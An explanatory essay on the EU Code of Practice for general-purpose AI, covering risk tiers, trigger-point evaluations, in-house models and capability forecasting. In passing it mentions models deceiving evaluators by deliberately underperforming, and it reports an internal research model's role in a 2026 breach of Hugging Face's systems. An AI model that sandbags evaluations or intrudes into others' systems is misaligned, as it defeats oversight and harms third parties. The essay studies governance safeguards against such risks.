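# Lifecycle Risk Assessment and Capability Forecasting in the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

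## What is the Code of Practice, and whom does its safety chapter concern?

The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the 2024 AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and on copyright, are for every provider of general-purpose AI models. The third, on safety and security, is for the few companies with the most advanced models. Those that sign commit to looking for severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to estimating when one of their future models will exceed the highest level of risk their models have reached.

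Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into their own products. Large language models are the usual example. A chatbot that runs on such a model is an "AI system", a separate legal category. The safety chapter covers only models, but companies must consider the software likely to surround a model.

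### The four duties in Article 55

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has applied to providers of models "with systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that others build on the model.

Such a provider has four duties. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

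The Act gives little more detail than this. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that a duty to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" leaves it unclear what a company has to do in practice. The safety chapter turns the four duties into ten Commitments, each with numbered Measures.

Article 55 of the Act covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. Yet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. It is therefore debatable how much a company owes under the Act itself while a model is still in training. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is much clearer. Signatories commit to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle",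 before and after release.

The Code also goes beyond Article 55 on forecasting, since the article does not require companies to predict what future models will be able to do. The requirement to estimate timelines comes only from the Code, and a company accepts it by signing.

### How a model comes to be classed as one with systemic risk

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as one with systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission can also classify a model this way by deciding that it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

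The first test is relative, so the models that meet it change as the technology advances. It is also hard to apply to a model that nobody outside the company has seen. The Act therefore adds a presumption: a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations. A floating point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of a language model at six times the number of its parameters (the adjustable values inside it) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data would come out just above the line:

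6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

For comparison, CSET gives 10^23 operations, a hundredth of that amount, as the level at which a model counts as general-purpose at all.

The Act counts compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training, as a proxy for what a model can do. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes it as "one of the relevant approximations" of capabilities. The count is cumulative and includes the main training run, the generation of synthetic training data and later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

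Compute also has the practical advantage that a company knows the figure early. Large training runs need planning and reserved hardware, so according to Recital 112, providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Under Article 52, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The Commission therefore learns of some models before they are finished, which gives some support to the broader reading of "development" in Article 55.

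A provider can challenge the presumption by sending arguments with its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. When the Commission has designated a model by its own decision, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons.

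The Commission can also change the threshold and, according to the preamble, is likely to need to. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow, including models no longer near the frontier.

### Why the Act relies on a code, and who wrote it

Codes of practice entered the AI Act during the final negotiations between the EU institutions. The idea apparently comes from a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed untested rules for general-purpose models and proposed mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Article 56 of the final law requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 contains the transparency and copyright rules for general-purpose models. For systemic risk, a code should address the types of risk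 and the procedures for assessing and managing them, in proportion to their severity and probability.

Under Article 55, providers may rely on a code of practice until there is a European harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. The Act also gave companies a reason to take part in the drafting, because the Commission could impose its own common rules if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. The Code was legally due on 2 May 2025, and the final text came about ten weeks late.

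The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to do the writing. In its press release *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), it counted 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, among them model providers, academics and civil society organisations. Nine of the experts were responsible for the safety chapter, in three working groups that the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists by subject:

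| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Governance risk mitigation | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, and Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament. The experts published three drafts for comment before the final text.

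### What a company gains by signing

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission explains in its questions and answers on signing that, for signatories, enforcement will focus on whether they follow the Code. Both the company and the AI Office therefore know what will be checked. The Commission also promised that, at the start, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every measure as acting in good faith and would help them implement the rest.

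Samwald and colleagues write in the chapter's objectives that adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Article 55 grants a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company is within the law, only to companies that follow harmonised standards, and only for the duties those standards cover. CSET was therefore too generous in describing this presumption as the Code's main attraction. Signatories can use the Code as an accepted way to show that they comply, but the AI Office can still find their case inadequate.

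The Code's legal status is also a little weaker than its first readers expected. The original Article 56 allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law, which would give the code general validity across the Union. In July 2025, CSET expected this to be the next step. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, removed the option. The Commission still publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate.

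Companies can sign or withdraw at any time. They can also opt out of a chapter, but they then lose the Code's benefits for the duties that chapter covers. When the text changes, the AI Office has to invite signatories to sign again, so they are not automatically committed to the new version. The Office is to review the Code at least every two years.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same four duties under Article 55. It must show by "alternative adequate means" that it fulfils them, and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects the company to explain why those measures are enough, and suggests a gap analysis comparing them with the Code. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The Code therefore has some influence even on companies that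 reject it. For example, if a company makes no timeline estimates, its gap analysis would have to explain why.

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission.

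### Who has signed, and how many companies the chapter covers

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026. The best-known developers of advanced models among them are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. A further company, xAI, has signed only the safety chapter and has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

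Meta is notably absent from the list of signatories. It had announced its refusal to sign before Euronews reported the first signatures on 1 August 2025, in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list has become shorter since then, and the Commission does not explain on its page which companies left or why.

The list of signatories does not reliably show how many companies the safety chapter concerns. Most signatories are not known for frontier models. A provider that has no model with systemic risk can sign only the other two chapters, or choose to sign the safety chapter as well. A company such as Meta can also have Article 55 duties without being on the list.

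The chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be covered. This fits the Commission's vague descriptions, which refer to "a handful of companies" in its questions and answers *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) and a "small number of providers" on the 2026 page. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, which would settle the matter, but its page on the Code contains no such list and no figure. CSET's examples of models in the class in mid-2025 give a lower bound of four providers. They were GPT-4 (OpenAI), Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google), Grok 3 (xAI) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic), and all four companies have signed the chapter. It is uncertain how far the number now exceeds four, but because the compute threshold is fixed, it is more likely to have risen than fallen since the chairs made their estimate.

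### The chapter's basic terms

Every signatory with a model in this class must assess four "specified systemic risks". The first is that a model helps people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or contributes to accidents with such materials. The second is loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at decision-makers in high-stakes positions. Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights.

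A signatory defines risk tiers for each of the four systemic risks that the Code specifies. Each tier is a measurable level of risk, which the signatory must define at least partly by what a model can do. A signatory might set one tier at the point where a model gives a novice substantial help in producing a known biological weapon, and a higher one where it helps experts design a new weapon. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For other systemic risks, a signatory may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

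The tiers and timeline estimates belong in the Framework, a company-wide document that describes how the signatory assesses and mitigates systemic risk and decides whether a risk is acceptable. The signatory must have a confirmed Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before that model goes on the market.

The Code does not prescribe where the tiers should lie or how much risk is tolerable. Companies must define their criteria in advance, which CSET considers a safeguard because they then cannot bend the criteria when deciding on a release. This safeguard is limited, because signatories may revise their Frameworks if they record what they changed and why.

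The Model Report applies the Framework to a particular model. The company uses it to describe the model, document its risk assessment and mitigations, and justify in detail its conclusion that the remaining risks are acceptable. The AI Office receives both documents in full, apart from any deletions in the Model Report that national security law requires. The public gets summaries at most, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

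## What must a developer assess while a model is being built, and after its release?

Throughout a model's life, signatories run quick tests and collect information about how the model behaves in use. Before release, and again when circumstances change, they fully assess every systemic risk they have identified. They may continue to develop, offer or use the model only if they find those risks acceptable.

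"Release" here means the legal event of placing the model on the EU market. A company does this when it first supplies the model there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it charges.

### When the duties begin

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the main run in which the model acquires its general abilities from a large amount of data. Any smaller experimental runs before it do not count. Everything the developer does to the model afterwards belongs to the same lifecycle, so the developer cannot start a new one by calling a fine-tuned version a new model. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its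 enforcement on them.

The notification duty in Article 52 can arise before training, because the Commission expects companies to estimate a model's total training compute before they start the large run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company has two weeks to notify the Commission, and it must give the figure to two significant digits and explain the calculation. If the estimate is lower, the company must keep monitoring compute use, since later training can take the model over the threshold. A company that contests the classification must fulfil its duties in the meantime.

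Under the guidelines, the lifecycle starts with the training run, but the duties for models with systemic risk apply only once a model meets the condition for classification. On a strict reading, that happens when the run passes 10^25 operations. This mismatch is trivial for a very large model, since a run of 1.6 × 10^27 operations passes the threshold after 0.6% of its compute. But a model that ends at 1.2 × 10^25 operations would be 83% trained by then.

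Notification also starts a four-week period for confirming the Framework, which must contain the company's plan for testing during development. Since notification itself can take up to two weeks, a company has up to six weeks to confirm its Framework after it knows that a model will cross the threshold. It must also confirm the Framework at least two weeks before release, but this deadline comes first only if it releases the model very soon after notifying. The AI Office must get access to the Framework within five business days of confirmation. An established signatory already has a Framework when it starts its next training run, but a newcomer could be well into training before it needs one.

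### Quick checks at trigger points

During development and afterwards, signatories run lighter-touch evaluations at trigger points that they have chosen in advance. Samwald and colleagues name six possible bases for these points in Measure 1.2. The examples in this table are invented:

| Basis | Example of a trigger point |
|---|---|
| Time | Every four weeks |
| Training compute | Each time the compute used so far doubles |
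| Development stage | After the end of pre-training |
| User access | Before outside testers receive the model |
| Inference compute | Before the model may use ten times as much computation per answer |
| Affordances | Before the model can browse the internet or run code |

Inference compute is the computation a model uses when it answers, and affordances are the things its surroundings allow it to do. Changes in either can make a model more dangerous without further training. A company that looked only at training compute would miss the added risk when a finished model gets access to powerful tools.

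The company must describe and justify its trigger points in the Framework. The points must be "appropriate", but the chapter sets no minimum number and no maximum interval between them.

Lighter-touch evaluations may be fully automated, and they need not meet the quality standards in Appendix 3 of the chapter. Under those standards, evaluations in a full assessment must be reproducible, and their results must hold outside the test environment. Evaluators must make a serious effort at elicitation, which means drawing out the model's full abilities with better prompts, additional training, tools and more computation. That effort must at least match what a relevant attacker could do. Evaluators must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for instance by deliberately performing badly. For most risks and methods, the appropriate time for this work is at least 20 business days, and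 independent outside evaluators must normally take part.

A company could hardly repeat all of that every few weeks, so the lower standard for quick checks is sensible. But a low score on a quick check for a dangerous task may only mean that nobody tried hard enough to get the model to succeed, whereas a high score still shows that the model can do the task.

### Monitoring after release

Once a model is on the market, the company must also monitor it until its retirement. Measure 3.5 lists many possible methods, including user feedback, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of misuse. If the company runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model there too. Some companies hide the reasoning text that a model produces before it answers from users. Since outsiders cannot study this hidden text, Samwald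 and colleagues suggest that the company monitor it.

Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, because safeguards can hide what a model can do. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they can normally delay the evaluators' publications by no more than 30 business days.

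Companies must also look for serious incidents involving their models, both in their own records and in outside sources such as police reports, news coverage and research papers. Once they learn that their model was involved, they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. They must also investigate the causes so that the findings can inform later risk assessments. Near misses can also require a new assessment.

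### From a quick check to a full assessment

When quick checks, monitoring or incidents give cause for concern, Measure 1.2 lets the company choose between broadening or deepening its assessment, for example by repeating a test with better elicitation, and starting a full one. The chapter sets no score or number of events for deciding between them, so the company has considerable freedom to judge how serious the concern is.

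In *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, GovAI identifies this as a problem for oversight. It finds that outsiders can see little of how companies escalate and respond to emerging findings on biological risks, before or after deployment. It also notes that evaluations have mostly covered standard releases, with less attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users a model on special terms. The chapter lists user access as a possible trigger point, but each company decides whether such a programme counts as one.

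A full assessment has four steps:

1. **Identification.** The company lists the systemic risks that could come from the model. The four specified risks are always on the list. For each risk, it develops scenarios of how harm might come about.
2. **Analysis.** It gathers general information, such as research literature and data on past incidents, and evaluates the model to the full standard. It then works out the paths that lead from the model to harm, and estimates how probable and how severe the harm is.
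3. **Acceptance.** It compares the results with the criteria in its Framework and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. **Mitigation.** If the answer is no, it adds safety or security measures and returns to the first step.

The estimates in the second step need not be numerical. A developer can rate a risk's probability as "unlikely" and its impact as "high". Such ratings are realistic for risks with little historical data, but they make it hard to compare two companies' results or to check later whether an estimate was right.

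At a minimum, the company must carry out a full assessment before it places the model on the market. After that, it must do another whenever something materially undermines its reasons for calling the risks acceptable, and every six months for the most capable models. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still fit. Measure 1.2 does not require a full assessment at a fixed point during training, so the company would do one before the model is nearly ready for release only if it got a worrying result or its own Framework required it.

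### The rule for proceeding

In the acceptance step, the company must add a safety margin to its criteria to allow for improvements in the model after the test, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that fail or that attackers get around. Samwald and colleagues list the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as one consideration. So a company whose mid-training assessments have repeatedly underestimated its finished models should use a wider margin. The chapter does not prescribe a size for the margin.

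Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with development, release or use only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If a risk reaches a higher tier, the company may still be able to justify proceeding if it has put in place the mitigations the Framework describes for that tier.

The company must also act before it proceeds if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations, and repeat the identification, analysis and acceptance steps. The duty to pause training is not listed but follows from the general rule, because a company that may not proceed with development has to stop.

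What counts as a determination during training is less clear. A company decides whether risk is acceptable as part of the full assessment, which may not take place until shortly before release. On a strict reading, the company would need a formal decision before it could train. More plausibly, it can rely on its latest decision, perhaps about an earlier model or an earlier stage, until a quick check gives it reason to doubt that decision. The rule's effectiveness would then depend on the quality of the quick checks.

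### An invented example

Suppose a company plans a pre-training run of 1.6 × 10^27 operations, which will take 100 days at a steady pace. It sets its first trigger point at 2.5 × 10^25 operations and adds another at each fourfold increase. It will test the model again after reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, and once more before staff get access.

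| Trigger point | Compute used | Share of pre-training run | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First compute check | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.6% | 2 |
| Second compute check | 1 × 10^26 | 6.3% | 6 |
| Third compute check | 4 × 10^26 | 25% | 25 |
| Fourth compute check | 1.6 × 10^27 | 100% | 100 |
| After reinforcement learning | More than 1.6 × 10^27 | Complete | 130 |
| Before staff access | More than 1.6 × 10^27 | Complete | 135 |

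Spacing the checks by multiples of compute is reasonable, since a model's performance tends to improve with each multiplication. But three quarters of the run falls between the last two compute checks. The next fourfold step would be 6.4 × 10^27 operations, which the company may never reach, so it needs the separate check after reinforcement learning.

The quick check for cyber offence consists of 100 automated hacking tasks. In its Framework, the company sets a risk tier at 60 solved tasks, but it treats the tier as reached at 50 to leave a safety margin of ten. It also investigates any score of 40 or more. The model solves 12 tasks at the first check, 22 at the second and 41 at the third.

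The third score is below 50, but it is high enough for an investigation. The company gives the model better tools and more attempts, and the model now solves 52 tasks. The quick check had underestimated its score by 11. With the safety margin, the model has reached the tier, and the company may continue training only if it can show that the risk is acceptable at that level. It might have to protect the model's parameters better against theft, because a thief could remove any safeguards. It then assesses the risk again. If it still cannot call the risk acceptable, it has to stop the run.

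Suppose the more careful test had given 45. The risk would be acceptable for the moment. But the score rose by 19 between the second and third checks, and a similar rise would take the model to 64 by the end of pre-training. The company can foresee that the model will reach the tier, so it has to prepare now. It would also be wise to add a check at 8 × 10^26 operations, around day 50.

The model can also change during a full evaluation. Twenty business days are 28 calendar days, so an evaluation that starts on day 25 ends on day 53. If training continues throughout, it will have used about 8.5 × 10^26 operations by then, more than twice as many as went into the version under test. The company would have to pause training or use its safety margin to allow for what the later training has added. The chapter does not settle whether training may continue during an assessment.

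The deadlines at the start of training could also let a newcomer pass the first three trigger points before it had to confirm the Framework that defines them. If the company estimated its compute only on the day the run began, it could notify the Commission on day 14 and confirm its Framework on day 42. This is an extreme case, because a company would normally know the size of such a run much earlier.

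### Keeping the assessments up to date

Signatories must review their Framework every 12 months, starting from when they place the model on the market. They must review it sooner if they have reason to think that it has become inadequate or that they are not following it, for example because of a major change in how they develop models or a serious incident with a similar model. The review covers past failures to follow the Framework and how signatories expect to develop and use their models over the next 12 months.

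Every six months, a company must give the AI Office an updated Model Report for its most capable models on the market, based on a new full assessment. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) and affordances have not changed, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month.

The company must update any model's report sooner if its argument that the risk is acceptable no longer holds. To make this easier to recognise, it must state in the original report the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. Additional training, new tools, more inference compute or wider use can be grounds for an update. When the company deliberately changes a released model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. For other changes, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish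 them.

### Exemptions for models that are similarly safe or safer

A company can save some work if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model", one it has reason to regard as safe. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know enough about the reference model, which the chapter presumes for the company's own models. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

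The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question. First, the company must foresee no materially different way the model could cause harm. Second, the model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. Third, the company must know of no other difference, for example in architecture or safeguards, that would make the model materially riskier.

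For that risk, the company then needs no outside evaluators before release and does not have to offer them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates, but it must still do the full assessment before release. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

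The exemption suits smaller or cheaper models. It is of little use for a new frontier model, which will usually score higher than its predecessors. It also has two weaknesses. Models released before the Code can serve as references without a full assessment under the chapter. And a model that qualifies through comparison can apparently become a reference for the next one, so several minor gains in capability could add up. The chapter requires a safety margin wide enough to cover the uncertainty in each comparison, but sets no limit on the total gain across comparisons.

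### Models used only inside the company

Companies often use a model internally before they release it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for internal use six months before its release. The chapter covers this period if the company later releases the model. Measure 4.2 applies to "use", which the glossary defines to include use by the signatory. The Model Report must also describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. However, the company may wait until the end of this period to do its full assessment.

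The duties for a model that a company never intends to release are much less clear. The full assessment, the Model Report, post-market monitoring and the 12-month review all depend on placing a model on the market, so at most the quick checks, the rule for proceeding and incident reporting would apply. Even these apply only if the chapter covers the model. That depends on the AI Act's definitions, which prevail over the chapter's own.

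A company may keep its most capable model in-house and use it to build the next one, and the chapter treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. A model can also cause harm outside the company without being released. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI later disclosed that a research model restricted to internal use had "the broadest confirmed role" in the breach.

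On a straightforward reading, the Act does not cover general-purpose models that a company has not placed on the market. Article 2 covers AI systems that a company either places on the market or "puts into service", which includes supplying them for its own use. For general-purpose models, it mentions only the market. The Act's definition of these models also excludes those used for research or prototyping before market release. Recital 97 in the preamble adds that the duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. The law firm AKD's guide, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, presents this exclusion as one of the basic rules on scope.

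Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the exclusion is narrower than it seems. The main argument also rests on Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, permissions and other software to be of much use for internal work, and a model combined with these is an AI system, so most important in-house models would be covered. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly apply to in-house systems with weaker, specialised models but not to those with the most capable ones.

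This argument has some force, but the recital's exclusion for purely internal processes applies "in any case", which suggests that it holds even when the model is part of a system. Recitals can also only help interpret a law's articles, not override them. Pistillo uses this principle to discount a different recital that would widen the research exemption. A company could likewise use it against the claim that building a model into a system amounts to placing it on the market.

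The Act has two research exemptions that a company might also invoke. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending at the first deployment, even if that is only to the company's own staff. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems made and used solely for scientific research. To separate such research from product development, Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from work on products and production processes. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault, but not one that improves the company's training methods. Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because some pure science is done on an enormous scale and EU data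 protection law interprets scientific research broadly, including privately funded work.

The European Commission's guidelines take a middle position on in-house use. They list it as an example of placing a model on the market if the use is essential to what the company supplies to others or affects people's rights in the Union. The Commission does not define "essential". A model that runs part of a commercial service would probably qualify. A model that evaluates job applicants in Europe might also qualify, because it affects their rights. A model that does research for the company's next product is harder to classify, but the case for calling its work essential gets stronger the more the company depends on it to build what it sells.

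Many of the companies concerned are American and could limit an in-house model to staff in the United States. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if employees in Europe use its output, but that argument relies on a provision about AI systems, and it is uncertain how regulators would apply that provision to a general-purpose model.

Andrš concludes that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Apollo Research, summarizing Pistillo's work, describes internal models as "not obviously" within the Act's scope and contrasts the Act with California's Senate Bill 53, which explicitly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. There are good arguments for covering at least some in-house models, especially those that a company's products depend on. But until the Commission or a court decides the matter, a signatory that keeps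 a model in-house has a defensible reason not to carry out a full assessment.

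## What must a developer forecast about its future models?

For each of the four specified systemic risks, and often for others, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its current models. It puts these estimates in its Framework, with reasons. The requirement is only one point of Measure 1.1, so what it means in practice depends on the exact wording and on how the signatory defines its tiers.

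### What the estimate covers

A signatory must make an estimate for every systemic risk for which it has defined tiers, so it must make at least four. For any further risk it has identified, such as a risk to public mental health, it must do so only if it uses tiers rather than other criteria.

A company must forecast when it "will have a model" beyond the highest tier that any of its existing models has reached. Competitors' models don't count, even if they are more dangerous. The word "have" matters because a company can have a model long before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. A forecast of the release date could be months too late to help prevent theft or misuse inside the company.

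The word "exceeds" is less clear. The more sensible reading is that each tier is a band that ends where the next begins, so a model exceeds one tier by reaching the next. If "exceeds" meant only passing the start of a tier, a company whose best model can complete 11-hour tasks could argue that it already exceeds a tier that starts at ten-hour tasks, which would leave nothing to forecast. Treating tiers as bands fits the glossary, in which a tier "corresponds to a certain level of systemic risk". It also fits METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, where the heading for this part is "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

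A similar gap exists for a company whose models have not reached any tier, since it has no "highest tier already reached" to exceed. Such a company would be safest forecasting its first tier.

A signatory has to forecast a date only for the next tier. METR includes two tiers for cyber offence in the template. A model reaches the lower tier when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and the higher tier when it can do the same with 40-hour challenges. A company below both has to forecast a date only for the eight-hour tier. But if the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, the company would reach the higher tier, which is about 2.3 doublings away from the lower one, about nine months later. A large enough advance could take a single new model past both. The company can voluntarily estimate dates for higher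 tiers, and it would be wise to do so when the tiers are this close together.

### How firm the estimate has to be

Developers must estimate when they "reasonably foresee" passing the tier. The chapter doesn't define this phrase, but in ordinary legal usage it means what a careful developer with the same information would expect. A developer knows its planned training runs and the test results of its unreleased models, so it should foresee more than an outsider can. It could not reasonably rely on a slow public trend if its own results showed faster progress, but it would not be at fault for missing a breakthrough that nobody had reason to expect.

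The Code sets no maximum horizon for the forecast, so a company that expects to stay below the next tier for many years still has to give and justify that estimate.

Samwald and colleagues write that estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions". The word "may" apparently allows a single date too, though that is the least useful format. A company that names only March 2028 doesn't show how far off it might be. A range of six to 24 months is better, but it doesn't show how likely the company thinks the outcome is to fall outside it. A probability distribution commits the company to a forecast that others can later score. METR's template has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, meaning the times by which the company sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing the tier.

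Companies may also draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates that they produce with other providers, which leaves room for joint forecasting exercises.

Whatever the format, the company must justify its estimate, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties". Under the glossary, "including" introduces a minimum, so the company must provide both. This may be the most valuable part of the requirement, because it gives the AI Office something to check before the forecast date arrives. For example, if a company has assumed that its training compute will triple within a year, the Office can ask after six months whether that is still the plan.

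### Why there is always a next tier

Measure 4.1 bases tiers on what models can do, though companies may add other elements, such as propensities or estimates of risk. Focusing on capabilities makes forecasting easier, because test scores often follow trends that a company can extrapolate. The probability of an attack is harder to forecast because it also depends on the attackers and their targets' defenses.

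A company whose model reaches the top tier of the scale must add another, because there must always be a tier that the model has not reached. In METR's example, the template has one tier for chemical and biological weapons, which covers models that make non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with weapons capable of killing more than 100 people. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had already decided, as a precaution, that their models might have reached the companies' own equivalents of this tier. METR says companies in that position need a second tier, and suggests setting it at the point where a model could raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme.

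Measure 4.1 requires an unreached tier for the model under assessment, whereas the forecast covers all of the company's models. A small model's unreached tier could be one that the company's best model has already passed. But the best model needs an unreached tier too, so the company always has a tier to forecast.

The chapter does not specify whether a company has "reached" a tier when it cannot rule out being in that tier. If the company treats the tier as reached, it has to forecast the next one. Otherwise, it has to estimate when it will reach a tier it may already be in, so its range would have to start at zero months. Treating the tier as reached is more practical, and it is consistent with applying that tier's mitigations as a precaution.

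The Code of Practice requires tiers to be "appropriate" but sets no distance between them, which gives companies considerable influence over their own forecasts. If a company spaces its tiers closely, it has to make new estimates often, and the AI Office gets frequent warnings. A company that sets only one distant tier may be able to forecast for years that the tier is still far off, even as its models become much more dangerous.

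### What the company has to prepare for

The Framework must also describe, at a high level, the safety and security mitigations that the company would need at each tier. The forecast covers only the next tier, so for that tier the AI Office learns both what the company has to prepare and roughly when it will need it. When introducing the estimates in the template, METR writes that they are meant to "help implement appropriate mitigations in time", though the chapter itself does not state this purpose.

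METR's two cyber tiers show how much the preparations can differ. The template includes these mitigations, among others:

| Stage | Eight-hour tier | 40-hour tier |
|---|---|---|
| Before development begins | Security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing the model's parameters | Security against sophisticated state-level attackers, and a warning to government cybersecurity agencies about projected capabilities |
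| Before internal use | No separate requirements | Full cyber capabilities only for highly vetted teams, in isolated test environments |
| Before release | Identity checks for users of advanced cyber capabilities, and monitoring for misuse | Background checks, continuous monitoring and limits on use |

METR presents these as examples and warns that they may not be sufficient. Other companies can choose different ones.

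In this template, the security measures have to be in place before development begins, so the company has to predict before training whether the model will reach the tier. Strong security can also take a long time to build. In August 2025, METR noted that the measures for the level it would later assign to the 40-hour tier did not yet exist, although the research organisation RAND had outlined them. A company that needs them would want well over a year's warning.

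### Other provisions about the future

Several other parts of the chapter also concern the future, and companies can use them to produce or check their estimates.

Measure 3.1 lists trend forecasts as one of eight possible methods for gathering general information when companies analyse a risk. Examples include forecasts of algorithmic efficiency (how much a developer can get out of a given amount of computation), compute use, data availability and energy use. Companies do not have to use this method, but under a recital on the precautionary principle, they should consider current research trends and adoption rates when identifying risks. They should not ignore a risk just because today's models are too weak to cause it.

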